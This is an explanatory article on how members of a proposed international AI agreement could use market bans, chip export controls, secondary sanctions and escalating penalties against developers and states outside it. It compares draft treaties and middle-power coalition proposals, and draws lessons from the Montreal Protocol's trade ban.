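# Market bans and secondary sanctions against AI developers outside an international agreement

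## What the penalties are and whom they would target

Market bans and secondary sanctions are economic penalties that members of an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could use against AI developers outside it. The agreement would bind only its member states, so a developer in a non-member state could continue work that the members had forbidden to their own companies. The members could then ban the developer's products from their markets, withhold the computer chips it needs, and punish firms in other countries that keep dealing with it.

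Most agreements that researchers have proposed would regulate training, the stage at which a model learns from data, once it uses more than a set amount of computation. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Computation appeals to treaty drafters because it runs on chips, physical objects from a few suppliers, which governments can therefore find, count and keep from a buyer.

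### A laboratory that moves abroad

A hypothetical case shows whom the penalties would target. A laboratory builds language models in a member state, under an agreement that forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It moves to a non-member state with forty of its researchers and prepares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a hundred times the limit but legal in the new host country.

Above all it needs chips. If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. An order of that size is hard to keep secret. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of an American non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, describes a supply chain that depends on very few companies. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of them. Only ASML,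 in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the smallest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips use. If those countries are members, their export laws apply to the laboratory's order at every stage of the supply chain. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls also apply to goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

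This works less well the lower the limit is. A single chip of the same kind would reach 10²¹ FLOP, the lowest of the proposed thresholds, in 29 days, and no customs service can watch for single chips. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with less computation, so members would have to lower the limit as algorithms improved. Each time they did, the smallest forbidden run would need fewer chips and be easier to hide.

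The laboratory could also rent chips over a network instead of owning them. Members can forbid their own cloud companies to serve it, including from their data centres abroad. It is harder to stop a data centre owned by a firm in a third country from serving the laboratory, but members can attach conditions to the chips they sell that firm or threaten the firm itself. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that members gather their chips into monitored clusters and check what runs there, which should expose an outsider who trains on members' machines remotely.

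The laboratory's third need is money. A member can forbid its residents to lend to the laboratory or buy its shares, and can freeze the laboratory's assets in the member's banks. *Sanctions Primer* (Collins-Chase 2023), a guide written for the US Congress, describes a 2021 US order that forbade Americans to trade in the listed securities of certain Chinese companies that the US government ties to China's military industry. None of these measures would block a grant from the host's own treasury, paid in its own currency.

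A member can write laws that apply to its citizens abroad, which makes researchers easier to reach than they may expect. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes to make it unlawful for a member's people to "fund, host, supervise, teach, publish, equip, or otherwise enable" banned research anywhere. Researchers who plan to return home, or who still have savings there, would have more reason to obey such a law than those who have left for good. The proposal also includes paid positions in safer research for former AI developers, so a laboratory outside the agreement would have to outbid the members for each recruit.

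Members can also target the laboratory's income. Its main product is probably a hosted model, which runs on the laboratory's or a cloud company's machines and which customers use over the internet. A member state can forbid the laboratory to offer this service to residents, order internet providers to block it, and stop card companies from passing on the payments. Some private users will get round the block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. But large customers, such as a bank with an enterprise contract or a software company that licenses the model to build into its own product, will seldom risk a fine for a slightly better model, because they have premises, auditors and legal departments in the member state.

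Penalties are hardest to apply when a laboratory releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The laboratory earns nothing directly from the downloads, but they build its reputation and attract customers for its paid services. A member state can tell its companies and agencies not to use the model, but it can't recall the copies, and because the model is free, there is no sale to ban.

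### Four kinds of penalty

An outside developer is a developer in a non-member state that does not follow the agreement's rules. *Market-access denial* means barring such a developer from selling or supplying its models and services in member states. For example, members could bar the relocated laboratory from selling subscriptions to their residents. *Input denial* means refusing an outside developer chips, chipmaking equipment or rented computing. For example, a member could turn down the export licence for the 29,000 chips.

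Both terms describe what the developer loses, whereas sanctions lawyers classify penalties by who has to obey them. *Primary sanctions* forbid a state's own people and firms from dealing with a target; a member's bank, for example, would have to close the laboratory's account. *Secondary sanctions* penalise foreign third parties for dealing with a target. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Banks Supporting Russia’s Military-Industrial Base* covers the United States' authorisation of such sanctions in December 2023 against foreign banks that support Russia's military industry. The two classifications overlap, so a rule that stops a member's own chip company from supplying the laboratory is both input denial and a primary sanction.

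As Collins-Chase explains, secondary sanctions force foreign firms to choose between doing business with the target and doing business with the country that imposes the sanctions. Suppose a bank in a third country handles the laboratory's payments. Its own country's law does not forbid this, and the members cannot change that law, but they can threaten to cut the bank off from their financial system if it continues. For most banks, the laboratory's fees would be tiny compared with the business they would lose. Governments, including American allies, often resent secondary sanctions because they see them as an attempt to enforce one country's law on another country's soil.

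### Three aims, three tests

Members might impose these penalties to stop dangerous training, to make it unprofitable, or to persuade the host state to join the agreement. A penalty can serve one of these aims well and another badly, so it matters which aim a government has.

If the aim is to stop dangerous training, the penalties should be judged by what outside laboratories still manage to train, and when. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, so it holds that one reckless project could undo the restraint of every member. On that view, a policy that stops nine out of ten outside laboratories has failed, although a long delay is still valuable if members use the time. Someone who fears smaller harms, such as a rise in cyberattacks, can accept a policy that only makes outside models fewer and weaker. Market bans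 alone do little to stop dangerous training, because a laboratory with a patient backer can finish its training run without any customers.

A ban that blocks only some sales can still make a laboratory unprofitable if the laboratory earns little outside member countries. Let M be the income it expects from members' markets, H its income from everywhere else, C its costs, and b the share of member sales that the ban blocks. The laboratory loses money only if (1 − b)M + H is less than C. Suppose it expects $2 billion from members and $1 billion from elsewhere, and its costs are $1.5 billion. A ban that blocks 90% of member sales leaves it with $1.2 billion in income, a loss of $300 million. If it could earn $1.5 billion elsewhere, even a perfect ban would only make it break even.

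An outside developer that spends nothing on safety rules can undercut companies that have to follow them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects those companies to lobby their governments against joining an agreement, and it recommends import bans on outsiders' AI services partly for that reason. A ban could therefore help hold an agreement together even if it did not slow the outside developer.

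Harming a laboratory will help persuade its host government to join the agreement only to the extent that the government cares about the harm. Collins-Chase distinguishes the "impact" of sanctions, the damage they do, from their "efficacy", whether they achieve the policy objective or deter others from the same conduct. Sanctions succeeded in about 23% of cases in one large study cited in the primer, 22% in another that covered targeted United Nations sanctions, and 34% in a third that counted partial success. These figures combine very different disputes, so they cannot be taken as the odds for an AI agreement, but they do suggest that targets usually refuse.

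The precedents that the MIRI Technical Governance Team offers are less encouraging than it implies. It cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and came under crippling sanctions. The sanctions have not made North Korea give up its weapons. They may have deterred other governments from trying to build their own, but that is hard to measure.

The conditions that Collins-Chase lists as favouring success include a clear objective, penalties that the sender can reverse, and coordination among several countries. Reversibility matters because a host that expects to stay cut off whatever it does has no reason to sign. Members would need to promise that signing would restore the host's access to chips and customers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes offering access to members' computing for socially useful work as a reward.

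### A small host or a great power

In the first case, the laboratory has moved to a small country that depends on trade with the members. The country makes no advanced chips. Its own customers could never pay for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so H stays well below C. Its banks need the members' currencies, and its government has to protect exporters with no stake in AI. Members can exploit all of these weaknesses while losing little themselves, and firms in third countries will find it easy to side with the members. The MIRI Technical Governance Team relies on this leverage when it observes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. A small country can still be hard to pressure if it is rich, since its treasury could pay for the run. Chips already inside its borders would also keep working until they wore out or became outdated.

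A great power is harder to penalize. Its home market may be large enough to cover the laboratory's costs, in which case, by the arithmetic above, a market ban fails. It can also fund the work with public money, build up its own chip industry, and retaliate so that members' own companies bear some of the losses. Collins-Chase notes that sanctions have less effect on a target with few ties to the American economy, and that the United States uses secondary sanctions in such cases. Secondary sanctions against a great power are costly, because third countries stand to lose a large market whichever side they choose.

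China is the obvious example, and the evidence on how far it can do without foreign chips is mixed. After a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that US export licences allow it to buy, while it tried to build its own. He also said that Chinese chipmaking was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both statements come from an official of the government that runs the export controls. The low number of orders is better evidence that China is willing to go without the H200 than that it can make a chip as good.

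Much of the confidence in input denial assumes that the United States, China and their close allies all join the coalition. The MIRI Technical Governance Team judges it virtually impossible for an outsider to produce the best AI hardware if they do. If China stays out, the coalition faces the one state that is already trying to copy every link of the supply chain. The coalition would be even weaker without the United States, because the designers of most AI chips, the dollar and the foreign direct product rule would all be outside it.

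### Where agreements stand in December 2026

No AI agreement with penalties of this kind is in force. Scholefield and colleagues observe that many existing international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, described this as a useful step from a summit without major breakthroughs. Bessent said the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how this would work.

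Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI from bad actors. They include no penalty for a state that stays out of the compact.

Evidence on whether such penalties work has to come from treaties on other subjects, older attempts to police online trade, and American measures against Chinese technology firms. No AI agreement bound those firms, so their cases are evidence only about what governments can enforce.

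## Draft AI agreements that penalise non-members

Researchers have drafted several AI agreements that would penalise non-members. Some would require member states to license their AI developers, while others would require them to ban the training of large models. A state can gain more by staying out of an agreement that forbids more, so the stricter drafts need harsher penalties.

### Certificates for states

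The mildest way to pressure a non-member is through trade rules like those that already govern airlines and ships. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states, not companies. To be certified, a state would have to hold its developers to an agreed minimum standard. In the version they sketch, the state would license any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, any company that trains models on a large scale, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre could not serve an unlicensed developer.

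Members would then admit AI products only if every state in the supply chain held a certificate, and would refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to states without one. A certificate would not guarantee exports, so a member could still refuse chips to a rival that met the standard.

The import rule covers much more than an outside developer's own sales. Trager and colleagues propose that members require any AI used in developing a product to come from a certified state. If a carmaker in a certified state wrote its braking software with a model trained in an uncertified one, members would turn the cars away. The carmaker would be penalised without having broken any AI rule, much as a bank can be under secondary sanctions. Most large manufacturers would probably drop the model. Catching those that kept using it would be hard, because a finished car shows no trace of the model that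 helped write its code. Auditors can follow certified timber from forest to shop, but here they would depend on the carmaker's own records.

Agreements that penalise non-members have a free-rider problem because each member would like the others to bear the cost of punishing an outsider. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, a state should have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. A member that kept buying from the outsider would then risk its own trade with the other members. Enforcement would become the default, and avoiding it would take political effort.

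They admit that this design could unravel if an important market left. Suppose a state's companies sell $10 billion of AI products to members, including $6 billion to one large country. If that country leaves, the certificate protects only $4 billion of sales, and the state may decide that cheaper AI from outside is worth more. Each departure gives the remaining members less reason to stay.

The scheme's great advantage for a target is a clear way back. A state that loses its certificate can read the standard, meet it and apply again. Aviation already works like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulators fall short of the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. When ICAO auditors found serious safety problems in the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey,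 Ukraine and the United States went there to train local officials, and the country resolved them. The IAIO would give similar help, and it would monitor companies for states that could not afford their own regulator.

Precedents from finance are more ambiguous. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, lists countries with weak controls so that others treat them with suspicion. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% by 2022. But Trager and colleagues caution that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so it is unclear how much crime the better rules prevented. An AI certificate would have the same weakness, because it would show that a state had licensing laws and inspectors but not that every laboratory obeyed the laws.

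They also cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. That supports the general approach, although states may accept trade penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep.

Trade law should not be a serious obstacle. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, provided they are not disguised protectionism. Judges may ask how much a restriction contributes to its purpose and whether a milder one would work. Trager and colleagues expect controls based on an international standard to pass this test as long as they are effective. A ban that is widely evaded would therefore be easier to challenge in court.

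A larger gap is that the scheme covers only civilian AI, leaving out systems that a state builds under its direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. A host government could protect a laboratory by moving it into the defence ministry, where the IAIO's standards would not apply.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also relies on certification but would withhold only chips. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state could import advanced chips only if an International AI Agency had certified its rules for the largest training runs. Developers would have to tell their government about such runs in advance, protect their models from theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Governments might later require approval before each run. When Belfield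 wrote, 10²⁶ FLOP was becoming the usual threshold for extra scrutiny, a hundred times the one in the IAIO sketch, so a state could join without giving up much.

He expects the agency to grow out of cooperation among the AI safety institutes of the United States and its allies, and the chip rule to build on existing American export controls. He too relies on the small number of suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear technology has between 6 and 59. He also projects that a leading training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, resources that no outsider could assemble in secret.

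Belfield says the case for his institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms sharply reduced the computation needed for training, or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites. His chip rule also contains no import ban, so an outsider with enough chips already in the country could keep training models and selling them to members.

### A halt led by the United States and China

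*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) draft treaty article by article. Members would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP rather than license them. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

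So the ban would start at the same threshold as Trager and colleagues' proposed licence requirement. Developers had passed that threshold long before the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. A state could benefit from staying outside the agreement just by letting its companies continue what others had been doing for years.

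The United States and China would have to join first and would form the initial Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. On those estimates, a halt by the two countries without penalties for outsiders would bring only a short delay.

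Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. They would also need authorisation to sell non-members any other chip made on a 28-nanometre or finer process, including smartphone processors. This would give members influence over a non-member's whole electronics industry, but would hurt many companies that have nothing to do with AI.

Members could easily buy AI chips from one another, but sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval. This is because chips last only a few years, whereas a state that joined, built chip factories and then left could supply itself for much longer.

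The treaty's articles do not ban imports of AI services from non-members. The MIRI Technical Governance Team recommends such a ban only in a separate essay, so the treaty text relies on denying non-members the inputs they need to develop AI. Non-members could even rent members' chips under monitoring, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end these rentals and also bar non-members from using members' models.

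### Duties not to assist

Controls on chips would weaken every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, the reduction would be 81-fold, and a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10²². The draft leaves clusters of up to sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, unmonitored. Sixteen H100s would need two years to train the model now, but only nine days after four years of better algorithms.

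To slow this down, members would have to forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and not assist it by funding, hosting, teaching, publishing or supplying controlled tools. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each member would have to stop the part on its own territory, so the company could not avoid the ban by dividing the work between countries.

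As drafted, this duty binds governments, and each member would also have to set up an agency to penalise researchers at home. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would apply the rule to people from member countries anywhere in the world, which goes further than the treaty text. Members would need to write the rule into their own criminal law, and they could arrest a researcher who had moved abroad only if their police or those of a friendly state could reach that person.

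The rule might work well against a sudden loss of talent. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 people, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly keep in touch with a group of that size. The rule would work less well over a decade, because tens of millions of people may have some basic technical knowledge of AI, and nobody can withdraw the papers and textbooks that an outsider could use to train its own specialists.

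### From sanctions to force

If export controls failed, members could take harsher steps. They would ordinarily begin with trade restrictions and economic sanctions, then restrict assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. After that they could sabotage AI projects through cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware by military action. The draft calls these last measures "protective actions" and would let a member go straight to them in an emergency.

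The trigger is credible evidence that anyone, in a member state or outside, is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. Under the draft's definitions, members would assume that any unauthorised development above the training limits was aimed at superintelligence. Credible evidence that the laboratory imagined in the previous section had moved abroad to prepare a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be enough, even though its new host had never accepted a limit.

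A single member could decide to act, but it would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. If the council can decide only by consensus, the United States or China could, on a plain reading, block a finding against itself. A small country hit by a mistaken strike would have little hope of redress.

The draft is clearer about how an action ends. The attacker must stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, when inspectors verify that the target has given up or destroyed its chips, or when the attacker concludes that the threat has gone. It may not use the action to change a regime or annex territory. These promises would give a target more reason to give in. But a host that expects sanctions to lead to air strikes has good reason to scatter and hide its chips as soon as the sanctions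 begin.

Joining would restore a state's access to chips, but leaving would be hard. The state would have to give twelve months' notice and, before it left, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A country with a chip industry would be giving up what lets it withstand pressure, while a country without one would lose little. The terms are therefore likely to attract countries without a chip industry, whose membership matters least.

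### A coalition without the superpowers

Another proposal concerns middle powers, countries with economic weight but no realistic chance of winning a race to superintelligence. It argues that they should form a coalition that could put pressure on the United States and China from outside. Otherwise, according to the proposal, they have to ally themselves with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty once it has won, a choice the proposal calls the "Vassal's Wager". The coalition could take its rules on chips, training and research from Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft.

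The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so no government would have to confront a superpower with only a few small partners. The threshold is meant to be high enough to exert real pressure and low enough to reach without either superpower.

The population condition is the harder one for rich countries to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together have less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India or several other large developing countries to join. Yet those developing countries have no technological lead to lose and more to fear from losing trade. Because the threshold does not count chip production, a coalition could also reach it without Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, and would then have little to withhold from non-members except its purchases.

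Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to all non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. Non-members would face harsher penalties if they crossed red lines by conducting AI research that the agreement identifies in advance as dangerous. As a non-member crossed more red lines, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack, which in their view would entitle them to use force in self-defence.

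All members would take each step together, so the target would know in advance what was coming and no single country would stand out as the one to retaliate against. The plan is also meant to start a bandwagon. As more countries joined, staying out would do a country more harm. Eventually one superpower could badly damage the other by joining first, because the last holdout would face the rest of the world alone.

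The proposal for a middle-power embargo concedes that it may come too late. If a superpower believes that superintelligence is close, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and even complete isolation may not stop it. Suppose isolation costs a country 10% of its output each year. If it expects to need ten more years to build superintelligence, it would lose a full year's output in total. If it expects to need two, it would lose only a fifth of that for the same prize. Economic penalties therefore deter less as superintelligence gets closer, and this applies to the sanctions in MIRI's draft as well as the middle powers' embargo.

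### Who joins first and how penalties end

The proposals would withhold similar things, but they differ much more in which founding members they need and in what a target must do to get relief.

| Proposal | Needed first | What outsiders lose | Who bears the penalty | Trigger | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Large markets; chip suppliers for the export controls | Sales of AI products; chips, models and other inputs | Developers in uncertified states; manufacturers that use their AI; members that fail to enforce | No certificate | Meet the standard, with the IAIO's help |
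| Belfield | The United States and its allies | Advanced chips | States without certified rules, and their developers | No certificate | Adopt rules that the agency certifies |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | AI chips and chipmaking equipment; assistance with banned research | Non-members; anyone working towards superintelligence | Staying out, for chips; evidence of forbidden work, for sanctions and force | Join, for chips; stop the work and let the coalition verify it |
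| Middle-power agreement | States with 20% of world output and 20% of population | AI hardware and software; sales of AI services; in the end, all trade | Non-members, including superpowers | Staying out, for trade limits; red lines, for heavier penalties | Join the agreement |

The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose could start with a few large markets and still reduce an outsider's sales, but their export controls on chips would fail if a major supplier stayed out and sold to everyone. Existing export-control groups try to prevent such sales with a "no undercut" policy, under which one member does not supply what another has refused, but this policy does not bind suppliers outside the group.

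MIRI's draft deals with the problem of supply by assuming that the United States and China will sit on the council and bring in the others. This makes its penalties formidable against a small country, but the draft has no answer if China refuses to join, which is the hardest case. Members could not simply apply the same articles to China, because half of the founding council would be missing. MIRI acknowledges that in 2025 neither government was concerned enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt.

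By contrast, the middle-power agreement can begin without the superpowers, but its members then have to coerce countries with far larger AI industries and great power to retaliate. Their best chance of success is to recruit the few middle powers on which chipmaking depends, but those are also the countries a superpower would put the most pressure on.

### Objections to pressing states that have not signed

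Under the law of treaties, an agreement cannot bind a state that has not consented to it. The certification schemes largely avoid this objection because members would only restrict their own trade, as states routinely do. An uncertified state could still regulate AI as it liked, but it would have to do without the chips.

The right to use force is much harder to defend. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, but a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would threaten every country so quickly that self-defence might have to begin before the attack. The precedents they cite are the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. They also warn that precedents show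 only that states can take such action, not that it works. Members would promise not to treat one another's protective actions as aggression, but a non-member that was attacked would have made no such promise.

A more practical objection is that outsiders will race ahead while members hold back. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that even harmless non-members cause trouble, because members have to pay to monitor them and might secretly move their own research to those countries. Monitoring would be especially expensive for small countries. The team proposes that rich founding members bear most of the cost in the early years, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work. That would make joining easier, but it would not persuade a government that wants superintelligence for itself.

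Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that middle powers could coerce the United States. He criticises a paper by the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI in which middle powers would threaten a former ally's digital infrastructure. In his view, the paper openly states what coercion would require and so shows that it is not feasible. Participants would have no way to back down, and each would gain a great deal by defecting.

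Leicht's evidence is the European Union's AI Act. Officials have repeatedly delayed its enforcement, and he expects American developers to ask their own government for help whenever a rule becomes a real burden. If Europe hesitates to enforce a law in its own market, it seems unlikely to join a total embargo. But governments that are reluctant to bear the costs of ordinary regulation might act differently if they feared for their survival. Leicht also accepts that countries with important positions in the chip supply chain have real leverage, although he thinks using it would be "economically suicidal".

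The middle-power agreement has faced a similar criticism. A critic pointed out that members might plan to share the costs of retaliation, but that the United States could put pressure on them one at a time. For example, $200 billion of losses spread evenly over twenty members with economies of $1 trillion each would be 1% of each member's output, but the same losses imposed on one member would be 20% of its output. Acting together lets members control the timing of their penalties, but the target still chooses which member to retaliate against.

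A co-author called this a good point and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Above all, he thought, governments would need to believe in the danger so deeply that even the best outcome of an American victory looked to them like the end of their own state. But heavy penalties for leaving would make governments more reluctant to join, and a coalition that depends on such strong convictions cannot count on trade incentives to hold it together.

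The same critic argued that a superpower two to five years from superintelligence would absorb almost any economic cost. The author agreed, and said this was why the proposal included a right of self-defence. He hoped harsh economic measures would at least slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. That aim is more modest and more believable than persuading a superpower to sign.

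Forethought, a research organisation, argues that middle powers should do nearly the reverse. It wants Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States against China and exploit America's need for them. An anti-superintelligence coalition would most want these same countries as members. But a country that offers Washington its leverage over chips in return for better treatment cannot also use that leverage against Washington.

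Official initiatives have not yet reached the stage of choosing between these designs. Britain's Manchester Compact, for example, has no penalties. In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. Because it is a national bill, it would not create an agreement that other states could join, and a national ban can stop a developer abroad only if it is backed by import bans, export controls or sanctions.

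## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 includes a trade ban of this kind, and every country eventually joined the treaty. The protocol restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1980s manufacturers used CFCs to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards.

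A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it is released, so a country outside the treaty could have cancelled out members' cuts while its factories took over their business. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members wanted the trade ban to bring every country into the treaty and to stop manufacturers from moving to any country that stayed out.

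### How Article 4 works

The original treaty required rich parties to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze their production and consumption of three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The 1987 wording of its trade article, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes as *Article 4*, gave each party one year from the treaty's entry into force to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties, so the deadline was January 1990.

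The export rules were looser at first. Only developing countries had to stop exporting to non-parties, from 1993. Rich countries could continue, but from the same year they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their own consumption. A country with a limit of 100 tonnes that sold 20 to a non-party would have only 80 left for its own users, which gave it a reason to press its customers to join. The parties later banned these exports for all members, as the amended text of UNEP's *Article 4* shows.

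The parties next turned to products that contained the chemicals and listed six groups, including refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners, aerosols and insulation boards. The list took effect in May 1992, and parties that had not objected to it had a year to ban imports of those goods from non-parties. The parties never made such lists for the chemicals they added later. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals were due to be phased out before a product ban could start.

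Article 4 also required the parties to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them. At the time, these goods ranged from electronics to frozen food. An expert panel reported in 1993 that traces of CFCs in such goods could sometimes be detected, but at great expense, and that a circuit board cleaned with CFCs kept no trace. The parties concluded in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was not feasible. This is a bad precedent for Trager and colleagues' proposal to refuse products that a company developed with uncertified AI, since the use of such AI would be just as hard to detect.

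Article 4 has weaker rules on technology. Parties must discourage exports of equipment for making or using the chemicals, and must not give new subsidies or credit for exports that would help a non-party produce them. Equipment for recycling or for developing alternatives is exempt.

The parties could exempt a non-party from the bans if it submitted its data and a meeting of the parties found it in full compliance. The OECD thought this exemption would help to defend the bans under trade law. An AI agreement could likewise exempt a state that refuses to sign but keeps to the limits and lets inspectors check. That would weaken the complaint that members were punishing the state for using its right not to sign.

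The parties could tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a decision that bound all of them after six months. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, and a country that didn't ratify it counted as a non-party for trade in that chemical. By September 1997, 163 countries had ratified the protocol, 116 its 1990 amendment and only 72 its 1992 amendment. AI limits would probably need tightening more often, as algorithms improved. If every reduction in the FLOP limit required ratification, many members could soon count as non-members for the models that mattered most.

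### Why countries joined

Forty-six countries adopted the protocol at the start, and it became the first environmental treaty in UN history that every country ratified, according to *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026). It could take effect only once countries with two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of ozone-depleting substances had ratified it, so members already made up most of the market when the trade ban began. The middle-power agreement has no such condition for chips. By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people in total, remained outside the protocol, and none was a significant producer or consumer.

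South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the OECD's main example of a country that the trade ban brought into the treaty. Its production of the controlled chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to substitutes to cost far more than the treaty's fund would pay. But in 1989 it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets.

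The parties could not have carried out much of that threat. Electronics were the standard example of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and the parties gave up on banning such goods the year after South Korea joined. South Korea therefore seems to have joined partly to avoid a penalty that never came into force. The OECD infers this motive from South Korea's trade figures and from what commentators wrote, and acknowledges that the country had other reasons to join, such as public concern, technical help and a ten-year delay for developing countries.

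India and China were less exposed, because each had a home market large enough to support its own CFC industry. They made clear that they would join only if rich countries paid enough towards the cost. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries had joined before the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund for the extra costs of compliance. The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and the parties set aside another $80 million for the accession of India and China. Membership then grew quickly, but some countries rapidly acquired CFC factories so that they could claim more compensation from it.

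The OECD says that nobody can separate the effects of the ban and the fund, but it suggests that the fund's money first brought in the two largest developing countries, which left so small a market outside that nearly every other country had a strong reason to join. Wagner (2016), an economic study of when countries join treaties, calls joining a "strategic substitute" when each new member makes the next country less inclined to join, as happens when outsiders can enjoy clean air that others pay for, and a "strategic complement" when each new member makes the next more inclined. A trade ban moves joining towards being a strategic complement.

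Cheap substitutes probably mattered as much as either policy, because they reduced what a country could save by staying out. In October 1986, eleven months before the treaty, DuPont, the main American producer, announced that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years given the right incentives. American industries had earlier argued that no affordable alternative existed. Companies that used CFCs were also moving away from them. Texas Instruments redesigned its production to reduce the need for cleaning circuit boards and saved over $300,000 a year. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, but the Chinese firms that switched to CFC-free technology exported more.

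### The black market in CFCs

As legal supplies of CFCs shrank, smuggling grew to an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1990s. *The Economist* reported that, for a time, only cocaine had a higher street value in Miami. Buyers mostly wanted to refill old refrigerators and air conditioners, because replacing or converting them cost more than buying illegal CFCs.

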